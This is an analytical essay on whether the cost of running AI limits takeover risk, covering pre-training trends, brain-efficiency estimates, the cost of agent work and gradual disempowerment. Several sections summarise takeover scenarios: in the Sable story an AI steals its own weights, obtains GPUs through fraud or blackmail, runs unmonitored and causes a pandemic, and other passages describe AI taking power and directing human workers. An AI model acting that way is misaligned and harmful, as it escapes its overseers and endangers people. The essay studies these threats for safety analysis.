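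The best evidence on pre-training comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models in November 2026. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning.

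Then pre-training began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), takes the figures as confirmation that pre-training can still improve models. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI acknowledges testing on only a small amount of text. The faster trend also covers less than a year. If it is real, Ord's starting assumption that pre-training had stalled or slowed sharply fits 2025 better than 2026.

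Better algorithms are probably another source of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it too falls over time. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP in training, counting reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). By comparison, Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on the later stages of training alone for its 2025 model Grok 4.

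Ord's formula has no term for better algorithms, which can make a model more capable without a larger training run or longer reasoning. Copies therefore need not become scarcer as models become more capable. But neither company's loss figures show how much inference its models use on each task, and the strongest systems of 2026 may still need a lot of it.

Policy could also push developers back towards inference. Pachocki proposed that they agree on common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and pause at each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic responded, according to Lorica's summary, that such limits would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that public-weight reasoning models with the same pre-training loss still improve about half as fast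 as the best public-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and more of the remaining progress would come from methods that can make each copy more expensive to run.

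## The case that a takeover needs few copies

Some of the writers most worried about takeover think the number of copies is the wrong measure of danger, though the arguments for plentiful copies and for scarce copies both rely on it. A better kind of AI might need very little hardware, or one system that thinks faster and better than any person might defeat a much larger number of ordinary ones. Some routes to power might need only a few agents in the right places. In any of these cases, high running costs would offer much less protection.

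### Human-level AI on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues from efficiency. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks large language models will never be able to do what some people can, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without help. He expects a different, brain-like kind of AI to do this. He guesses that it would run at human speed on something like one consumer graphics card, and that a developer could also train it on one.

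His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, which he takes to be one general learning algorithm repeated many times. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it differs little between chimpanzees and people, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets.

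The hardware estimate comes from an earlier Byrnes essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which starts from a report on the brain's computing power by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies two quantities:

- Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) each second.
- Reproducing the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

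The result is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, with a midpoint of 10^15 on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes prefers the low end of both ranges and treats 10^14 as a very conservative upper bound, which is slightly more than the roughly 8 × 10^13 that Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, can perform. He thinks the real requirement could be about 100 times lower than a simulation of nerve cells would suggest, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor of 100.

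Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one such gaming computer would be enough for a system with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. This estimate applies three years after the method becomes widely known, so it is weak evidence of what the first such system would need.

He also expects training to take little compute, less than a thousandth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. Ten H100s running at full speed could perform a thousandth of that in about three weeks. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to build such a system.

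This reverses the usual relation between training and running. In Karnofsky's calculation, the computation used in training could run one copy for 300 million years, while a 20-year-old engineer's brain has had only 20 years of computation. If Byrnes is right, the ten H100s that trained his system could run only about 100 copies, at 10^14 FLOP per second each. He thinks the world's existing chips could later run hundreds of millions, but his scenario doesn't depend on those extra copies. He expects the progress from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond human ability to take at most two years and no more than 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, the same progress takes AI researchers millions of person-years of work.

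### What estimates based on the brain leave out

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible with a brain's computing power, but developers may not find an equally efficient algorithm, and if they do, it might not suit their chips.

Readers commenting on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gave much higher figures. One put the requirement at about 10^17 FLOP per second, arguing that the brain's connections are sparse, while graphics chips reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, so most of a chip's operations would be multiplications by zero. Another, an engineer who works on inference chips, calculated that storing one byte per connection would take 68 terabytes, and estimated that this would require 960 data-centre GPUs and perhaps $50 million of equipment. Byrnes replied that software doesn't have to copy the brain connection by connection.

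He has since become less sure about memory himself. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. After a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes but left his probabilities unchanged. The new limit is about four times the card's memory, although he also argues that most memories are dormant at any moment.

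The range therefore runs from one gaming card to about a thousand data-centre GPUs. Any large AI company could afford that many GPUs, but most of the small groups in Byrnes's scenario couldn't.

A more serious objection, from a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, is that inefficient versions would come first. The reply argues that someone will probably automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. To match top experts, early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime. If running a copy also took 1,000 times as much computation as Byrnes estimates, each copy would need about 100 H100s, which would cost $200 an hour at the earlier example's rate of $2 per chip-hour. Developers would then face the familiar compute constraints until the algorithm improved.

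Byrnes answers that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a startup or university group might find the new method first. But a company with a large cluster could copy a promising method long before it became efficient, and would have strong reason to. *Brain Efficiency* adds that if brains are already close to the physical limits of efficiency, human-level AI will become feasible only near the end of the long improvement in computer chips, and later progress will be slower.

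Events since 2025 have also weakened part of Byrnes's case. He predicted that language models would remain research aids, like programming software, rather than become autonomous researchers. But in July 2026 Anthropic reported that a language model, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in a cryptographic scheme (described below). A more efficient algorithm may still exist, but if someone finds it, the world will probably already have a great deal of capable AI. His central expectation, that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like that of 2025, now looks less likely.

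### One fast mind instead of many workers

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable is dangerous because of the quality and speed of its thinking. They compare it to "200,000 brains sharing memories" rather than 200,000 people talking to one another.

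AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version, quotes the book's figures. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable thinks in long lists of numbers called vectors, at 100 per second on each GPU, and produces more than a trillion in total. If each vector counts as one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much.

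After it escapes, Sable runs on much less compute. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable steals its own eight-terabyte weights and gains access to 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud or blackmail. One unmonitored instance then runs continuously and coordinates the others.

Even this small number of copies needs a lot of computing. If the GPUs were H100s, it would take 100 of them just to hold one set of weights, so 2,000 could hold at most 20 sets. Renting all 2,000 at $2 an hour each would cost about $35 million a year. At the book's rate, they would produce 200,000 vectors per second, which equals the number of words 60,000 people could think per second at 200 words a minute each. Sable also has many other copies, but other people pay for them. Companies run it on their own networks, the public uses a smaller version, and during a pandemic that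 Sable causes, every GPU in the world runs the smaller version to design treatments.

The argument that capability matters more than the number of copies draws on chess. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human opponent. Adding more human players wouldn't change that. Byrnes quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess at a superhuman level. Byrnes also argues that even if millions of moderately capable AI systems were already at work, a much smarter one could outbid or overpower them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls it plausible that a single AI gains control of the world through a breakthrough that its rivals lack.

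Chess is an unusually favourable example because its rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. To build a new weapon or win over a government, an AI has to learn how materials and people behave, and thinking faster speeds up only part of that work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, and much of that time was spent on testing and manufacturing. Even Sable needs three years after leaving the laboratory to understand itself well enough to redesign its own mind.

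The figures in the story are also illustrative. Yudkowsky and Soares present only its ending as a prediction, so Sable's 2,000 GPUs reflect what they find plausible, not what a takeover would require. AI in Context changed Sable into many separate copies that reason in ordinary tokens, to show that the danger doesn't depend on a new design. That makes the scenario more like existing systems, but it also reintroduces their running costs.

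### Routes that need only a few agents

According to a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum commentary on Karnofsky's scenario, his conclusion is plausible but doesn't depend on having hundreds of millions of copies.

Its author doubts that anyone could make good use of so many copies. Someone would have to organise them, and turning their research into products would take factories, trials and regulatory approval. The first developer would probably have only six months to two years before its rivals caught up.

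The commentary's author argues that a few systems could become dangerous because of where governments put them. Karnofsky's training run would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, so the author expects governments to pay for much of the work and treat it as a matter of national security. They might build sites with their own power supplies and protection against spies and missiles. Karnofsky imagined that rogue AI systems would need a headquarters where nobody could switch them off, and a government would have built them one. The secrecy that kept out foreign agents would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that something had gone wrong. A rival government, afraid of falling behind, might then build its own system with less care.

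This route is plausible, but the author holds the conclusion only weakly and never estimates how few systems would be enough. A government that guards an AI also controls its power supply, so the AI would have to keep the trust of the people inside the site until they could no longer stop it.

Causing a catastrophe without taking power might require even fewer agents. Byrnes thinks one or a few systems with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably arrange a deadly pandemic. An AI capable enough to do that kind of harm could do it almost regardless of how much computing power everyone else has.

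### What it cost to break HAWK

A recent case in cryptography shows how little a single hard result can cost. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model worked for 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

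If the 60 hours were clock time, the work cost about $1,700 an hour, far more than most people earn. But $100,000 is very little for a discovery that two years of expert review had missed, and making it didn't take millions of copies. An AI with similar skills might find a way into a well-defended computer system, which could be the hardest intellectual step in a takeover.

Mythos Preview had a human partner and worked on a mathematical problem, where a failed idea wastes only time and money, while a failed step in a takeover could get the AI shut down. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack didn't give anyone access to anything. A takeover would also require many steps to succeed in turn, and a ten-step plan whose steps each work 90% of the time works only about 35% of the time. The case is good evidence that a few agents could make a dangerous discovery, but weak evidence about whether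 they could act on it undetected.

### Taking power and keeping it

The main objection to all these scenarios is that, after taking over, an AI would still need electricity, working chips and someone or something to repair them. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* treats such self-sufficiency as a requirement for any lasting takeover, because an AI that harms the people who maintain it endangers itself. A self-sufficient population would need a large part of the modern economy. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* lists robots, chip factories, refined silicon, machine tools, energy, roads and bridges.

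In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when this could happen. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

They also disagree about how many people an AI would still need before then. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee says tens of millions, because many jobs are scattered and hard to automate completely. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone still has to be there for the rest. He adds that chip factories depend on unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart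 production.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks humanoid robots need better software more than better bodies. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years. But Lee points out that a robot that needs repair every week is of little use, and a production count doesn't show how long each one lasts. His doubts about the next few years are more convincing than his 50-year median, which leaves little room for AI to speed up the engineering.

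An AI that depended on people to survive might still try to destroy humanity if it didn't care about its own future. Byrnes compares this to murder-suicide and considers it possible, but less likely than an AI having long-term goals that its own survival would serve.

Byrnes also thinks an AI could do without people almost from the start. In his 2023 essay, he imagines an AI server, a solar panel and one remote-controlled robot on an otherwise empty Earth. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, the two build more, and the population keeps doubling. Solar panels and chips can last for decades, so the AI would have time to learn how to make new ones. But this argument works only if he is right that the AI would need little computing. He acknowledges that the story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. An AI that needs a data centre would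 also need far more electricity than a few salvaged panels could supply, and the grid would probably fail within days or weeks without its staff.

A better reply is that an AI could take power and keep people working. Sable does this by designing a disease that lets it choose whom to save, then keeping the survivors at work on the infrastructure until robots can replace them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects rapid industrial growth to begin with people working under AI direction, before robots take over the physical work. Even Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing willing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes, though, that people wouldn't put up with it.

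An AI's need for human workers makes early human extinction less likely, but it doesn't rule out a takeover. Dictators also depend on the people they rule, who often can't remove them.

Relying on human workers makes the number of copies matter again, because the people who run the power supply could shut it off. An AI would have to direct workers, watch them and prevent them from organising. If it relied on 30 million workers and each agent could manage 100, it would need up to 300,000 agents. It might get the chips to run them by taking over, but if it started with only a few copies, it would have to gain control of those chips while people could still shut it down.

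## The case that control is lost gradually as AI work undercuts human work

People might also lose control without any AI coercing anyone, simply because employers, governments and customers kept choosing cheaper AI over people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and most people can buy things only because someone pays them to work. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. This dependence may matter even more than votes and boycotts.

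If AI did most of the work, states and companies would depend far less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They expect companies that keep people in charge to lose business to companies that don't. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for AI, and people stop training for work they expect AI to take over. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if the state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people would become more dependent on the state when it already had less need for their work. All of this could happen without any AI planning it, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

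In the milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios don't specify their social mechanisms well enough. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why companies would adopt AI, but they explain less convincingly why voters would not act while they still had influence.

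A more adversarial version starts from Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will improve continuously but fast, and that people will hand large parts of the economy to millions of near-human assistants. Here the assistants' goals differ slightly from what their developers intended. People may suspect this and use them anyway, because each company or country fears that a rival will. All copies of one company's model might share the same goals, so the AIs could split into a few factions. At first, people could do enough damage to make bargaining with them worthwhile. Once AI ran the economy and perhaps the armed forces, people would be safe only if some faction still valued them. The change might take three or four years and could end in open conflict, though it begins with the same purchases as the peaceful version.

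### When AI is cheap enough to replace people

Cost matters more directly here than in the other scenarios. A developer may run AI researchers at a loss, and an escaped AI may steal computing time, but an ordinary employer won't keep paying more for AI than for equally good human work. If AI costs more, the mechanism stops. An employer gains by replacing people on a task when:

Cost per finished task + set-up cost ÷ number of tasks < cost of having a person do the task

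The cost per finished task includes failed attempts and checking. Set-up includes connecting the AI to a firm's records and adapting it to the firm's procedures.

Suppose an insurer's AI costs $1 for each attempt at a claim, half its attempts succeed, and checking a successful one costs $3. Each finished claim then costs $5 before set-up. If set-up costs $100,000, the total is $6 per claim for an insurer with 100,000 claims and $25 for one with 5,000. If a person costs $10 per claim, only the larger insurer saves money by switching to AI.

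Replacement can therefore start in some occupations long before others. Neil Thompson said in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that automation pays best for tasks with many workers or high wages, and for simple tasks that don't require great accuracy. Brookings reports that AI could technically do 80% of the tasks that computer vision can address, but automation is cost-effective for only 23% of them, weighted by wages. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) puts the figure at about 11% when each firm pays for its own system, and much higher when one system serves the whole economy. The cost of a language model can be spread over many more kinds of task, so these figures probably understate how much work language models could take over.

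The price of running a model doesn't seem to keep businesses from automating tasks. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), computing and mathematical tasks cost businesses over 50% more than sales tasks but make up far more of their use of Anthropic's models. The report concludes that cost plays an "immaterial role" in which tasks businesses automate, but its data cover only tasks they already consider worth paying for. On the office tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), agents were much cheaper and faster than people but did worse work than junior staff, so a buyer may still have to pay someone to correct it.

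*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of checking will fall much more slowly than the cost of running AI, because checking takes human time. It describes a "Runaway Risk Zone" of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In the insurance example, if a person cost only $4 per claim, the larger insurer would lose money by paying $6 for AI with checking. Without checking, it would pay $2 per claim, but half the decisions would be wrong. It would accept this only if the mistakes came to light late or harmed someone else. AI could therefore displace people while checked AI work still cost more than theirs, and the work it took over would go unchecked.

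A later rise in the price of AI might not reverse the shift from human to AI work. Catalini and colleagues point out that experts learn by doing junior work, so a firm that automates junior jobs will eventually lack people who can check the AI or take over from it. AI would have to stay cheaper than human workers only until those skills had disappeared.

### How scarce chips can protect wages

AI that costs little to run may still be expensive to hire, because its owner could use the same chips for something more valuable. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith gives an example of this principle, which economists call comparative advantage. In an hour, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 as an electrical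 engineer, so using it as a doctor would give up $1,000. The human therefore keeps the job despite being a fifth as productive.

The argument depends on how many agents there are. Suppose an economy has 20,000 workers and two kinds of job:

- An agent's hour is worth $200 in engineering and $60 in bookkeeping.
- A person's hour is worth $20 in engineering and $30 in bookkeeping.

There is enough engineering work to occupy 5,000 agents, and enough bookkeeping to occupy either 20,000 agents or 40,000 people. Running an agent costs its owner $2 an hour.

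| Number of agents | Where agents work | Hourly price of an agent | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | All in engineering | $200 | $30 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 in engineering, 5,000 in bookkeeping | $60 | $30 |
| 16,000 | Engineering is full, and bookkeeping has too few places for the rest | $2 | At most $1 |

With 4,000 agents, engineering firms bid the price up to $200, so no one hires an agent to keep books. With 10,000, some agents do bookkeeping, but agents and people together still can't do all of it. With 16,000, the spare agents compete for work until their price falls to the cost of running them. An agent does as much bookkeeping as two people, so a person can charge no more than half an agent's price. The drop is sudden because the example gives each kind of work a fixed value up to a fixed limit. In a real economy, the value of extra work would decline more gradually.

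In Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), automation first raises wages and then lowers them, and wages can collapse before machines can do every task.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing can do all valuable work and the supply of computing keeps growing. In this model, a worker's wage can't exceed the price of the computing needed to do the same work. People may keep some jobs indefinitely under that limit, but only jobs the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. The paper also finds that workers would earn more in total than before AI, since they could otherwise go on producing as they had.

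Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while workers today would start from partial automation. AI might also compete with people for materials, space and energy. Smith acknowledges this problem. Horses lost their place in cities partly because the land for their stables became more valuable for other uses, and AI's owners might outbid people for energy in the same way. He expects governments to prevent this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would have less and less reason to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate of a roughly one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years.

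Whether chips will be scarce enough to protect wages is also disputed. Smith argues that a richer society will always find new high-value uses for AI, so it will never become free to use. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* replies that most jobs need too little computing for this to matter. It assumes 100,000 tokens for an hour of routine human work and 10 billion for an hour of frontier research. In its scenarios, AI's abilities usually limit how much human work it replaces, and there are chips to spare. The author admits that the token figures are mostly intuition, and they would be too low if human-level work needed the heavy inference that Ord describes. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Scarcity will therefore probably protect mainly the jobs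 that only the best models can do.

A shortage of chips would slow the shift from human to AI work. In Restrepo's model, if chips are the limit, AI takes over the tasks that need the least computing first, and wages adjust smoothly. If chips are plentiful and AI's ability is the limit, AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it, and wages can drop suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that an industry divided into all-human and all-machine firms can also switch abruptly once machine production becomes cheaper. Disempowerment that is gradual across the economy could therefore be sudden for people in a particular occupation.

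### Keeping a job but losing influence

Comparative advantage protects jobs better than it protects control. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Even with good wages, they could lose the influence that comes from being needed. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows, and half the workforce could stop working without much harm to the economy, so a strike would achieve little.

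Losing control this way could take a long time. Restrepo measures workers by the computing power needed to replace them. At the low end of his range, 10^15 FLOP per second per worker, replacing 3 billion workers would take about 3 billion H100s. The Decoder reported 15 million H100-equivalents, and with that many, workers would still earn over 99% of income under Restrepo's formula.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how much AI must need people for them to stay as well off as before. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of all resources to match their old standard of living. An AI that doesn't care about people gains by leaving them that tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without their help. This assumes that a tenth is also enough to keep human workers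 and institutions going. If the AI would lose less than that, people will stay as well off only if they can impose large losses on it or it cares about them. If AI remains a tool, the same reasoning applies to whoever controls it.

A shortage of chips can keep AI dependent on people, but it also pushes AI towards the most valuable work, which may include choosing investments, planning military operations and advising ministers. Bookkeepers could keep their jobs while AI made more of the important decisions. However, cautious organisations might hand those decisions over last, because mistakes in them do a lot of damage and can take years to discover.

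### What workers delegate to AI now

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. Twenty percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1%. In an earlier Epoch AI survey, covered in Futurism's *Task Masters*, 20% of full-time workers said AI had taken over tasks they used to do themselves, and 15% said it had given them new tasks.

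Most use of AI at work is more modest. Even among people who design software, only 10% said AI did all or nearly all of that task. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that the most common use was searching for information or technical help, at 37%.

These figures are weak evidence that control is being lost. They show that some employers and workers already prefer AI to another person for particular tasks, which is the first step in the mechanism. But a worker who gives a report to AI this week can give it to a colleague next week, and Epoch AI cautions that moving tasks doesn't necessarily mean replacing workers. Its respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. They could have trusted the AI too much, or they could have checked the work carefully and found it good.

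Influence could still shift while people keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. For these teams to have a cost advantage, the AI would only have to make its user cheaper to employ than an unaided worker. If the teams then displace unaided workers but their work reflects human values less well, important decisions could drift away from what people want, even with a person in every team.

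Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. A rise in either would be much stronger evidence than the delegation surveys, especially if organisations could no longer find people able to take over those decisions again.

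## What an hour of agent work costs compared with an hour of human work

An employer choosing between a person and an AI agent wants to know what each costs for the same finished work. Their relative cost also affects whether a developer can afford to staff a research programme with agents, and whether an escaped AI could earn more than it spends on chips.

Discussions of this question often confuse running hours with replaced hours. A running hour is an hour of active agent session. A replaced hour is work that would take a person an hour, however long the agent takes to do it. An agent that costs $30 per running hour and does a person's hour of work in six minutes costs $3 per replaced hour.

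### The price of a running hour

On recent programming tests, an hour of an AI agent's running time cost much less than an hour of a software engineer's time. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran AI models on 21 tasks for Rails, a framework for building websites, with three runs per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of its 63 runs for $75 in total, or about $1.29 per success. Its median run took 5.4 minutes, so an hour of running time cost roughly $13. The same calculation gives about $12 for Claude Opus 5 and $20 for the older Claude Fable 5. The hourly cost was lower on a much longer job. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), one of the largest tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark cost $2,600 for 19 days of unattended work, or less than $6 per hour.

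The projections in Li and Bye imply a wider range. They calculate that if a fifth of the computing power shipped from 2025 through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If all the hardware shipped in those years ran frontier models nonstop, it would supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing the revenue by a fifth of those hours gives $9 to $91 per running hour, depending on how the revenue and labor estimates are paired. The two low estimates together give about $45, and the two high ones about $18.

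These are the prices customers pay. A developer that runs agents on its own chips pays only the underlying cost, though it gives up whatever it could have earned by using those chips to serve customers.

### Ord's estimate of the cost of a replaced hour

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace, and whether that cost was rising. He pointed out that forecasters were extending the trend in time horizons without asking what the longer tasks cost. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000 times larger and were generating about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Researchers had also made models far more efficient, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of the best performance had still grown exponentially.

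Ord's measure divides the cost of doing a task at the limit of a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a task of that length costs $20, the hourly cost is $10. Ord used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the amount it can spend per task. He couldn't simply use METR's total spending on each model, because METR deliberately keeps spending until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes goes far past that point.

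On this chart, the cost of human work rises in proportion to the length of the task, at about $120 an hour for a software engineer. The curves for the AI models rise steeply at first and then flatten. Ord found the point on each curve where the hourly cost was lowest, which he called the sweet spot, and compared the cost there with the hourly cost closer to the model's limit.

| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per replaced hour |
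|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Software engineer | Best rate | $120 |

The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their sweet spots. The highest figure, $350, is instead o3's hourly cost at its limit, where it still fails half the time.

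Costs climb as a model nears its limit because each extra dollar adds less to the length of task it can do. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 needs about $10 to reach a horizon of 45 minutes and $240 to reach two hours, which is 24 times the money for less than three times the length. He treats a model as saturated once a 10% increase in spending lengthens its horizon by only 1%.

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance was rising exponentially. If so, the horizon trend partly reflects heavier spending, and practical use will fall further and further behind it.

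He acknowledged the chart's weaknesses. It covered few models, and some of them didn't submit answers until the budget ran out, which distorted the ends of their curves. He hadn't fitted a trend line or plotted cost against release date. The prices for o3 and GPT-5 also seemed to be METR's estimates based on the cost of o1, an expensive older model, so their true costs could be several times lower. This is serious because those two models account for most of the upward trend.

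### Why the same tests can give a much lower figure

A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated each run's cost from its token count, then selected successful runs on tasks about as long as each model's horizon. For current frontier models, the typical cost was about 3% of what a person would cost, or $3.60 for work that would take a person one hour at $120 an hour. This ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

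The reply also checked whether progress depended on a few very expensive successes. Among the tasks that models completed, the longer ones cost no more relative to human work than the shorter ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model may finish only the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

Its most useful test estimated how fast horizons would have grown if nobody had paid more than a set fraction of the human cost. For each task length, it multiplied the estimated chance that a model would succeed by the estimated chance that a success would cost less than the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. Since 2024 this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at a quarter of the human cost, capped at 1/32 of it, or not capped at all. The tightest caps ruled out some models but slowed growth only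 slightly.

The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord divides a spending limit by a time horizon, while the reply uses what the runs actually cost. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of every length, so success on a four-hour task can raise the horizon of a model that completes only half of its two-hour tasks. The spending limit has to cover the four-hour task, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. This can overstate the hourly cost, as can using the limit when a run costs less.

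GPT-5 needs a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon between one and two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. According to the reply, measuring cost by the limit overstates the typical hourly cost by 9 to 64 times across models.

Epoch AI separately estimates that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that is $1 to $10, while an engineer would cost $50 to $100 for the same work.

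The reply's 3% figure covers only successful runs. Including failed runs noticeably raised the ratios for OpenAI's early reasoning models but barely changed most others. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a 50% success rate doubles the figure to 6%. The calculation also assumes roughly equal numbers of input and output tokens, because METR's records give only the total. These problems make the exact level uncertain, but they would have to change costs by a large factor to hide a rising trend.

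So the data on METR's software tasks support the reply's view that longer horizons have not made typical work less affordable. Ord's figures measure only the cost of pushing a particular model beyond what it does easily. That cost could still matter for the first human-level system if its developer uses very heavy inference to get the last part of the system's ability.

### When people become the better buy

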